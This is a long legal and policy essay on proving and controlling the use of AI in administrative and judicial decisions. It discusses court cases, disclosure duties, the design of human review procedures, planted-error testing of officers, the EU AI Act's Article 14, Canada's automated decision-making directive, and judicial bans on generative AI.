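Invented authorities are good evidence that nobody checked the text, but a single wrong reference does not prove that a machine wrote it. Courtready, a legal research company, checked nearly 2,500 Federal Court decisions published since January 2025 and found 38 (about 1.5%) that attached the wrong catalogue number to a case. Mach (2026), in *Organization's audit of Federal Court decisions finds dozens of inaccurate citations*, reports the company's concern that readers would wrongly blame AI. The cases were real, and giving one the wrong number is a much more ordinary mistake than quoting a ruling that does not exist. But people make strange mistakes too. In October 2026 an American trade judge accepted that "outlandish" errors in a brief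 were the lawyers' own editing mistakes, according to Law360's *Trade Court Spares Attys Sanctions Over 'Outlandish' Errors*. Several invented authorities in one decision, as in *ARIHQ*, are much harder to explain innocently.

A leftover chatbot message, like the one in the Esquel judgment, is better evidence of AI use than any wrong citation, but it doesn't show whether the decision-maker asked the chatbot to make the decision or only to improve the writing. The prompt will usually show which, if the office has kept it.

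Time stamps can mislead when read alone. Daily Hive's *Canada is using AI to speed up immigration applications* reports that an immigration lawyer, Mario Bellissimo, saw refusal reasons with exactly the same time stamp as the processing of the application and doubted that anyone had reviewed it. He may have been right, but an officer who worked in a spreadsheet for twenty minutes and then saved everything at once could leave the same record. A sequence of times is more useful, as it was with the emails and signatures in *Carrascalao*. If the system generated the refusal on Monday, the answer arrived on Thursday, and the officer approved the refusal nine seconds after opening it on Friday, the authority would need to explain how the officer had considered the answer.

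A log of the documents each officer opened would be better still. If the officer never opened the answer, the authority would have to explain how the officer could have read it, such as from a printed copy. A log showing that the officer had it open for six minutes would help the authority, although it cannot prove that the officer read anything. The log can also support different grounds, since an unopened answer points to rubber-stamping and a rejected draft that a manager sent back for approval points to fettered discretion.

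An authority that has deleted its logs may say that it does so routinely, and deleting them before anyone complains is not concealment. After *Mehrara*, though, a Canadian department would find routine deletion harder to defend, and a judge might draw an inference against the department, as the Australian judges did from the minister's silence in *Carrascalao*.

### Statistics about the decision-maker

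In *Safavi-Naini v Gauthier* (2025), a medical resident in Ontario lost a discrimination and harassment claim before the province's human rights tribunal. She asked the tribunal to reconsider, offering a table of "win rates" as evidence that the adjudicator was biased towards respondents. The table covered only 16 of the adjudicator's nearly 300 decisions. Fasken's *Data Mining the Decision-Maker* explains that the tribunal also rejected the method, because a party must prove a closed mind from the adjudicator's words and conduct, not from statistics about past results.

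The data were plainly inadequate. The wider point also holds for win rates, as the Australian court in *ALA15* recognised, because an adjudicator may simply have heard many weak claims. Figures on how often an officer accepts AI drafts differ in one respect, because an audit can compare the officer's response with the quality of each draft.

Suppose an officer approved 980 of 1,000 drafts, and an audit later finds that 80 of the 1,000 were clearly wrong on the file. The officer rejected only 20 drafts, so must have approved at least 60 of the 80 wrong ones. This would be good evidence that the officer seldom checked, and could help overcome the presumption that the officer had considered everything. It would not show what happened in the applicant's own case. Nor would it show a closed mind, unless the officer caught errors that favoured applicants and let through those that harmed them.

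### Getting a court to consider the evidence

John LaPaglia, an American consumer, collected several kinds of evidence against an arbitrator but never got a ruling on it. He had lost a claim against Valve, which runs the online game store Steam. In April 2025 he asked a federal court in California to annul the award, alleging that the arbitrator had "outsourced his adjudicative role" to AI. According to SVAMC's *US Court Considered whether to Vacate an Award*, he relied on how quickly the arbitrator issued the 29-page award, 15 days after the final written arguments and over the winter holidays. The arbitrator had also mentioned using ChatGPT for other writing and wanting to finish before a trip.

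None of this proves much, because an experienced arbitrator can write 29 pages in two weeks, and someone who has used ChatGPT before may not have used it here. The petition also complained that the award contained facts about the games market that nobody had put in evidence. That complaint is more serious, because relying on such facts would be unfair even if the arbitrator had found them without AI, since the parties had no chance to respond to them.

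The weakest piece of evidence was a law clerk's test, which asked ChatGPT whether a person or an AI had written one of the paragraphs. According to the petition, quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), ChatGPT listed awkward phrasing, redundancy and overgeneralisation as signs of AI, but these were common in lawyers' writing long before ChatGPT's release in 2022. A chatbot's guess about authorship should carry almost no weight without evidence of how often such guesses are right.

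The court dismissed the petition for lack of jurisdiction in December 2025, without considering any of this. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* explains that a federal court needs its own basis for hearing such a case, and that LaPaglia's petition raised no question of federal law and involved less than the $75,000 required for a dispute between citizens of different states. No appeal appears to have followed. The case is therefore not authority for or against an arbitrator's use of ChatGPT.

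A New Zealand authority might try to avoid review by arguing that the machine's output was not a decision. In *Yorston v Attorney-General* (2026), a man complained that Ministry of Justice software had produced an inaccurate report of his criminal convictions, which he said had harmed him in later court proceedings and job applications. The Ministry admitted that the system had confused conviction dates with sentencing dates. The High Court had thought the report could not be reviewed because producing it was "essentially mechanical".

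The Court of Appeal disagreed, according to Simpson Grierson's *Automation under review*. The Ministry ran the system and was responsible for its accuracy, and police and judges relied on it every day. The court considered that producing the reports was an exercise of executive power and must be open to review. But the Ministry had already corrected the errors, which left nothing to decide, so the appeal failed and the court did not finally settle the point.

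*Yorston* would help someone whose only complaint was about a score or report that no official had considered. That seems better than protecting a public body *because* it left the work to software. But the ruling does not make proof easier. Yorston could compare the report with his own criminal record, and the Ministry admitted the error, whereas an applicant who has never seen the AI draft cannot check it against anything.

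### Would a duty to disclose help?

Karas (2026) points out in *AI and accountability* that applicants must show how a tool affected the decision but often cannot get the information they need. The obvious remedy is to require decision-makers to disclose their use of AI.

Canada's Federal Court already requires lawyers to disclose their use of AI. In *Hussein* (2025), a lawyer filed arguments citing two cases that an AI research tool had invented, and admitted using the tool only after the court had repeatedly asked for copies of the authorities. The court held that this conduct justified a costs order. The judges in the Chinook cases placed no matching duty on officials. It seems odd that a lawyer must disclose using AI to challenge a refusal when an officer need not disclose using it to write one. Disclosure by the officer is more important, because a refusal takes effect unless someone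 challenges it, whereas a lawyer's arguments bind nobody and the judge has to check them.

Disclosure would also let people object in time. The licensing applicant could ask for the draft and correct its mistakes, or ask for a different officer to look at the answer. An officer who has to record that the draft came first may also take more care to show that they considered the answer.

The case against a duty to disclose AI use is stronger than it first appears. If every letter included the sentence "we may use AI tools", nobody would learn anything from it, and the authority might still argue that recipients had waived their objections. Adé's disclaimer was more specific, but it also included a claim that an officer had verified the content, which was hard to believe. The false job description revealed the mistake, not the disclaimer.

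Disclosure could also encourage hopeless challenges. In several of the Chinook cases, applicants who knew that the officer had used the tool built weak arguments on that fact. Honest officers would attract complaints for using AI to fix their grammar, while an officer who secretly pasted a file into a public chatbot would disclose nothing. Authorities may also argue that explaining a fraud indicator would help people evade it. That is a reason to withhold some details of how the indicator works, but hardly a reason to hide that a draft refusal existed.

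Rules against using AI do not remove the problem of proof, because a judge who breaks them has a strong reason not to disclose it. After *La Presse* reported in March 2026 that a Quebec judge's decision cited fake cases, the province's courts adopted joint guidelines that forbid judges to use generative AI for legal reasoning or for drafting their reasons. According to *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision* (Lee, 2026), judges may still use it to correct or translate text they have already written.

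The most useful disclosure would concern the particular case. Canada's immigration department now sends officers' decision notes with refusal letters, as IRCC's *Explaining application refusals* (2025) announced. Haghshenas had complained that his notes did not come with the letter, and Brown told him that he should have asked for them. Applicants no longer have to ask. But the notes still come from the office that made the decision, and if an AI system helped to write them, they are open to the same doubts as the refusal.

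If an authority kept the original draft, the time it was generated and the officer's changes, and gave these records to anyone who challenged the decision, applicants would know most of what the Chinook applicants could only guess at. They would learn whether the refusal came before the answer and whether anything changed afterwards. But if the officer had opened the answer for six minutes and changed nothing, the applicant would still have to persuade a court that six minutes was not enough.

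## Designing human review that the law would accept

A licensing authority could avoid most of these disputes, and keep both its officers and its software, by changing the order in which they handle a file. No court has approved a model procedure for AI-assisted decisions, so the authority would have to work one out from the rulings on advisers, files and copied reasons.

### Before the officer opens the file

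Investigators who collect complaints and officers who decide on licences would use separate systems, or at least separate accounts with their own instructions and stored material. This meets the objection from *Isbester*, because no investigator could write the prompts for the officers' system or leave private notes in it. The officers would still receive the investigators' evidence, but only through the file, which the applicant can see.

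A clerk would then remove anything both damaging and irrelevant, such as the noise complaint about a house where the applicant once lived. This is the simplest answer to a complaint like the one in *CNY17*, because material that never reaches the officer cannot have a subconscious effect. Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006), in *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*, showed how strong that effect can be. They gave each of five fingerprint examiners a pair of prints that the examiner had matched in an earlier case, but said that the prints came from a notorious mistaken identification. Although the sample was very small, three of these experts contradicted their own earlier work by saying that the prints did not match, and a fourth could not decide.

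A clerk can also remove too much. If the clerk took out the applicant's ten clean years along with the noise complaint, the officer would overlook a relevant fact, as the minister did in *Peko-Wallsend*. The authority should therefore give the applicant a list of what the clerk removed, so that the applicant can ask to have something restored.

The authority would also send the applicant every adverse point, including any risk flag and the basis for it. Nobody would generate a draft until the applicant had replied or the deadline had passed. This would satisfy the hearing rule and remove the main fact behind the allegation of prejudgment. It would add little delay, because the officer had to wait for the answer anyway. Staff could meanwhile use AI to put the complaints in date order.

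### A first view before the recommendation

The officer would next read the complaints and the answer, and record a provisional result with the main grounds for it. The system would show its output only after that. Colombia's Constitutional Court approved of a judge who had worked in this order. The record would rebut the objections of rubber-stamping and unlawful delegation, since it would show that the officer had thought about the case before seeing the output.

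*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments that tested the effect of seeing AI advice before or after making a judgment. Participants judged defendants accused of various crimes, with advice from what they believed was an AI system. Wrong advice made their judgments less accurate, particularly when they saw it before forming their own view. The participants were not judges, but their task is closer to the licensing officer's than reading a mammogram is.

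Recording a view before seeing the AI's answer can also make people too attached to that view. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who had to record a provisional reading first agreed with the AI less often, whether or not it was right. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. A lawyer could use this finding to argue that the first view is prejudgment. The argument should fail if the officer read both sides before reaching the view and the form calls it provisional, because reaching a view at that stage is the officer's job. The argument would be stronger if the office's records showed that officers never changed their first view, whatever the system pointed out.

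Officers may not like the procedure. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested several ways of making 199 people think before they accepted an AI's suggestion, including asking them to decide first. These methods reduced over-reliance more than explaining the suggestion did, but participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best. A busy officer might type "refuse" in the box and move on. The form could prevent this by asking officers to state the applicant's best point and respond to it, which they would struggle to do without opening the answer.

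### Arguments for both results

The system would generate the best arguments for refusing the licence and for renewing it, each with references to the file, instead of recommending refusal. In White's case, the High Court of Australia counted a similarly balanced document in the minister's favour. The officer would also have to choose between the two sides, making it harder to argue that the officer merely adopted the machine's answer.

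Some evidence suggests that hearing both sides helps people who depend on someone better informed. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael and colleagues (2023) asked participants to answer questions about a story that they could not read in full. When two human experts argued for opposite answers, participants were right 84% of the time. When a single expert argued for one answer, which was correct half the time, participants were right 74% of the time. The present licensing system resembles the single-expert arrangement. However, licensing officers might benefit less from hearing both sides, since they can read the whole file. Language models may also argue differently from people.

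Presenting two cases can also create a false balance, because a language model can write a fluent argument for renewing almost any licence, even one held by an operator who has repeatedly put customers in danger. The officer must be free to write that one of the cases has no merit.

### Equal effort and a full record

If the authority still wants the system to recommend a result, accepting the recommendation should take the same effort as rejecting it. This responds to the complaint of fettered discretion. Officials using the Home Office's IPIC tool have to give an explanation only when they reject a recommendation, which is the design to avoid. In the experiment with 2,784 participants, people corrected fewer mistakes when doing so took extra effort, which supports the change.

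Officers should have to give a short explanation that addresses the applicant's main point, whether they accept or reject a draft. Requiring a single click for either choice would treat both equally but would be useless. Officers also need to know that rejecting a draft will not harm them. Fox Rothschild's *Effective human oversight of automated decision making systems* (2025) summarises *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) by the European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data. According to the law firm's summary, the Supervisor wants people who oversee automated decisions to be able to act independently "without fear of repercussions". Spain's data protection regulator, the AEPD, would assess a reviewer's authority, competence, capacity, diligence and independence, according to its *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*. For example,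 an officer who must finish 60 files a day may have the authority to reject a draft but lack the capacity to do so.

Finally, the office would keep the first view, the system's output, the officer's changes and a log of the documents the officer opened. These records would matter most in a challenge, where disclosure is otherwise a problem, but they are also useful to managers. The law firm DLA Piper advises organisations to record and analyse overrides, and to use patterns of disagreement to improve the system and the training. In a checklist for EU institutions, the EDPS (2026) recommends oversight that is clearly defined, properly documented and proportionate to the risk. The full procedure would be disproportionate for a renewal that nobody opposes, and if an authority demanded it in every case, officers would soon fill in the form mechanically.

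### Why agreement rates mislead

A manager can easily measure how often officers agree with the system, but that rate is a poor guide to whether the review works. Suppose the system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong. Officer A overrides ten, eight rightly and two wrongly. Officer B overrides exactly the 50 that are wrong. Officer C reads nothing and overrides 50 at random, which gives the same 95% agreement rate as Officer B.

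| Officer | Agrees with the system | Wrong recommendations caught | Wrong decisions left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99% | 8 of 50 (16%) | 44 |
| B | 95% | 50 of 50 (100%) | 0 |
| C | 95% | 2 or 3 of 50 (about 5%) | about 95 |

Officer A made 44 wrong decisions by accepting 42 bad recommendations and overriding two good ones. Without any review there would have been 50, so the review prevented a net six mistakes in 1,000 files. A manager who checked only A's ten overrides would find that eight were right, and might think the review was more effective than it was.

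The perfect reviewer and the random one have the same agreement rate, so a low rate does not prove that an officer reviewed independently. Nor does a high rate prove rubber-stamping, since an officer who checked 1,000 sound recommendations would rightly agree with all of them. An agreement target makes the problem worse. If the authority required 95% agreement and the system's errors then rose to 100 in 1,000, officer B could meet the target only by knowingly approving 50 wrong recommendations, which would be strong evidence that the target fettered the officer's discretion.

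The authority needs to know what share of wrong recommendations officers catch and how many right ones they wrongly change. The log alone cannot provide either figure, because it does not show which recommendations were wrong. To find out, a senior officer could decide a random sample of files again without seeing the original result. But if 50 of 1,000 recommendations were wrong, a sample of 100 files would include only about five of them.

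### Testing with planted errors

Planting the errors is more efficient. The testers take closed cases in which the right result is clear, change the names, attach a wrong recommendation to each and put the files in the officers' queue. The officers know that the office runs these tests but not which files are tests. The software stops every test file before a letter goes out.

Airports have long tested baggage screeners in this way, by projecting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. This makes sense when real threats are rare, because people are more likely to miss rare objects. *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) found that people searching images for an object missed it 7% of the time when it appeared in half of the images, and 30% of the time when it appeared in only 1%. If a licensing system improved from 50 errors in 1,000 to five, its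 officers might therefore become worse at noticing the errors that remained. Planted errors give officers more to find, so the test may also keep them alert.

Using more test files gives a more precise estimate of how often an officer catches errors. If an officer catches 12 of 40 planted errors, the best estimate of the officer's catch rate is 30%, but given chance alone, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 18% to 45%. Ten test files would reveal almost nothing about one officer, but ten for each of 30 officers would reveal a good deal about the office as a whole.

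Testers should plant wrongful renewals as well as wrongful refusals. If an officer caught 70% of the wrongful renewals but 20% of the wrongful refusals, that would suggest a leaning towards refusal, because carelessness alone should affect both. It could also support a complaint under the bias rule. Testers could also give otherwise identical files an address on the east or west side of the town, to find out whether officers check one group's drafts less thoroughly. This comparison would avoid the difficulty in *ALA15*, where nobody had analysed the cases behind the statistics.

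These tests have limits, because officers may learn to recognise the planted files and testers can plant only the mistakes they have thought of. A draft that subtly undervalues an apology is harder to invent than one that cites the wrong business. There is also no agreed pass mark. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out how hard it is to define when oversight is effective, or when reviewers understand a system's limitations well enough. Even without a precise standard, an authority can see that 16% is poor. If its managers learned that officers caught so few errors and did nothing about it, the next applicant could use the test results as evidence.

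### Can human review make a bad system look acceptable?

Ben Green, an American researcher on government algorithms, thinks that rules requiring human oversight often do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies and argued that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight the policies expect. He argued that the policies therefore legitimise flawed algorithms, because officials and vendors can point to the human reviewer instead of dealing with the flaws, and can blame the reviewer when something goes wrong.

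Later evidence supports much of this. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (European Commission Joint Research Centre, 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy made hiring or lending decisions with AI advice. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as one designed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. Chen and colleagues describe the same danger from the public's perspective in their warning about "human-washing".

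Green does not conclude that governments should remove the human. He wants an agency to justify using an algorithm for the task at all, and to produce evidence that people can oversee it in the way proposed. The public or its representatives would review that justification before the agency adopted the system. Under this approach, the licensing authority would have to run its tests before giving the system to officers, and publish the results.

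A better procedure might work where the weak oversight in Green's evidence failed. The experiments on deciding first give this some support, though they show improvement rather than reliability. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, analysed 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to help where the person was already better than the AI. This is a reason to have officers do more than check the machine's arithmetic, and to give them tasks they can do better, such as telephoning an applicant to clear up a confused answer.

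More basically, catching errors is only one purpose of human review. The licensing statute gives the decision to an officer, and natural justice gives the applicant somebody to persuade. Even a system that made fewer errors than any officer would not satisfy either requirement unless the legislature changed the law. This answers the suggestion that the human is pointless, but it does not answer Green's point about legitimacy. The measures described above can make a reasonably good system lawful to use, but they can't fix a bad one. An authority whose system wrongly recommends refusal in 300 cases out of 1,000 should repair or withdraw it, however conscientious the officers are.

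### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

The current *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act, published by the European Commission, requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output and stop it. They must also be able to "disregard, override or reverse" the output in any particular situation, a requirement close to the rule against fettering.

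Article 14 mentions automation bias, especially where a system gives information or recommendations to a human decision-maker. But the provider only has to enable overseers "to remain aware" of the tendency, and the experiments with radiologists and doctors show that awareness and training may achieve little on their own. Article 14 also concerns what overseers are able to do rather than what they actually do. An officer with an excellent interface and a prominent "override" button could still approve forty refusals without opening an answer. The system might comply with Article 14 even though each decision was unlawful because the officer rubber-stamped it.

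The Act goes further for remote biometric identification, such as a match from a street camera. Nobody may act on an identification unless at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, though EU or national law can relax this for police, border and asylum work. Separate confirmation matters because a second officer who sees the first one's approval may simply agree with it. A licensing authority could use a similar rule for refusals that would close a business.

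None of this applies yet. Most of the Act's rules on high-risk systems were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them a few days beforehand, according to the National Law Review. Under the amended *Article 113*, Article 14 applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices. One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service has since updated, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards by October 2026.

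The listed uses include AI that helps courts to research and interpret facts and law. An ordinary trade licence does not obviously fit any of these categories, so an authority in the EU might not have to comply with Article 14 for this system. It would still have to consider the *SCHUFA* ruling on automated decisions. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* reports that, under guidance the Dutch regulator published in July 2025, reviewers must also consider relevant factors beyond the algorithm's inputs. For the licensing officer, these factors include the applicant's late answer.

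### Canada's directive

Canada's federal government instead issued a directive to its own departments, which covers situations like the licensing officer's. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* confirms that the directive applies when a system gives an officer a recommendation, a score or even a summary, and an officer makes the final decision. Departments therefore cannot avoid it by adding a human in the loop. The directive covers about 97 federal institutions, but not the tax agency or any provincial or city licensing office.

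Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a department must first assess how seriously a decision could affect people, on a scale from I to IV. The table below shows some of the consequences of that rating in the 2023 version.

| Level | Likely effect on people | Who decides | Who approves the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none, brief | The system may decide alone | No special approval |
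| II | Moderate, short-term | The system may decide alone | No special approval |
| III | High, hard to reverse | A human must make the final decision | The department's deputy head |
| IV | Very high, permanent | A human must make the final decision | The Treasury Board |

Refusing a licence that someone needs to earn a living would probably be level III. The department would then have to train its staff, either have at least one qualified expert review the system or publish its specifications in a peer-reviewed journal, and explain each refusal to the applicant. These requirements are closer to Green's institutional review than anything in Article 14 is, because much of the work happens before the system goes into use.

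The directive is weaker on what the human has to do. At levels III and IV, a person must intervene at specific points, but a quick click at each might be enough. The levels also do not determine who may lawfully decide. If a statute gives a level I decision to a named officer, the directive cannot transfer it to a machine.

In its *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), the Government of Canada proposed that departments record complaints and human overrides and use them to find and correct problems. This would be a useful addition as long as nobody treated the number of overrides as a score. Officer A's eight justified overrides would show the department where to look for the other 42 mistakes.

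### Bans for judges and tribunal members

Several courts and tribunals have preferred to ban AI from the decision itself. In March 2026 the chief justices of Australia and New Zealand published a new edition of their guide to judicial conduct. Justice Emilios Kyrou, the head of Australia's Administrative Review Tribunal, later quoted it in a speech. Judges "must not use Generative AI for judicial decision-making", but the prohibition does not cover "supportive uses" (Kyrou, 2026).

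Kyrou's own tribunal, which reviews decisions by Australian government officials, is stricter with its non-judicial members. They may not use generative AI to get guidance on the outcome, produce any part of their reasons, or get feedback on reasons they have already written. They also may not enter case material into any generative AI application, so they cannot use one to summarise the file. They may use it for general research if they check the results. Kyrou knew of no case in which anyone had criticised an Australian judge or tribunal member for using AI to decide.

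The Canada Industrial Relations Board, which hears labour disputes in federally regulated industries, issued a shorter statement the same month, the *Policy Statement on the Use of Artificial Intelligence by the Board* (2026). The Board states that its members do not use automated tools or generative AI "to render their decisions", and that each decision reflects their own analysis. The statement does not mention research, summaries or editing, so a party cannot tell from it whether a member may have used AI to prepare for the hearing.

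### Where does support end?

Kyrou complains that the chief justices' guide does not define supportive uses, and adds that an edit meant to clarify a sentence can change its legal meaning. The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Judicial officer guidelines to support the safe use of AI* recommended the same combination of a ban and an exception, and deliberately left out a fixed list of permitted uses because the technology would soon date it. Its comparison of official guidance abroad shows little agreement. Utah allows judges to use AI for legal research, New Zealand allows it with extra care, and England and Wales advises against it. New South Wales does not let judges use it even to proofread a draft judgment, whereas Australia's High Court planned to test a closed AI tool for editing.

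The commission's examples reveal a weakness in the distinction. It treats summarising as supportive, but would not let judges use an AI assistant to check and comment on a draft. Sir Colin Birss has already reached a view when he uses AI to check his drafts, whereas a judge who reads an AI summary before reaching a view may never learn of a fact the summary omits. Under the authorities on prejudgment and failure to consider, the summary is more dangerous. Comments on a draft also carry risks, because a judge might change the result in response, but the judge's earlier version still exists for comparison.

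A better limit would depend on what the tool contributes and when. A judge could use AI to find cases or correct spelling at any stage, but would have to reach and record a view on a disputed issue before asking the tool to evaluate it. The judge could use summaries of evidence only as a guide to documents that he or she also reads. The Administrative Review Tribunal's code already partly takes this approach, because it names outcomes, reasons and feedback instead of relying on the word "supportive".

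### A ban or controlled use?

The case for a ban is strongest for judges and tribunal members. People accept an adverse judgment partly because a particular person listened to them and decided. Justice Perry, whom the commission quotes, believes that any use of AI, however limited, in expressing judicial reasoning could undermine public confidence. A clear ban also spares honest judges from having to prove that an AI draft did not influence them, and removes the temptation to accept one when they are busy.

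Victoria's Supreme Court opposed restrictions on AI that merely supports decision-making. It told the commission that its reasons "stand on their own" and that an appeal can correct any errors in them. That argument is less convincing now that a language model can write good reasons for a decision that nobody has considered.

A ban would, however, deprive judges of help with long files, which matters to the many asylum claimants waiting for an appeal. It is also hard to enforce, because a judge might break it without knowing. Kyrou points out that Microsoft's Copilot may suggest changes of substance when asked only to proofread, and that judges cannot always be sure whether a research product contains undisclosed AI.

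Controlled use depends just as much on people following the rules. In April 2025, the courts of Chubut, the Argentine province where the Esquel appeal judges sit, adopted directives that allow AI to help with ideas or drafts. The Poder Judicial del Chubut's *Acuerdo Plenario N° 5435/2025* (2025) requires a trained professional to review every output before using it and forbids anyone to delegate a decision to a machine. A trial judge who had reviewed the output properly would have deleted the chatbot's message about text "ready to copy and paste".

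Breaking a ban would not automatically make a decision unlawful, because breaching a code of conduct is not a ground of judicial review. But it could change what the fair-minded observer thinks. If a member of the Administrative Review Tribunal secretly asked a chatbot who should win, the observer would know that the member had broken a rule meant to keep the decision independent, and would be more inclined to suspect that the answer had influenced it. The member would also find it hard to argue that such help was a normal part of the work.

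A complete ban would be harder to justify for the licensing office, because it handles thousands of mostly simple files and its officers have always worked from other people's summaries and proposals. Controlled use is reasonable if the officer reads the answer first and the authority regularly tests whether officers catch mistakes. An authority that can't take those precautions would do better to limit the system to sorting documents and tidying letters that an officer has already written.
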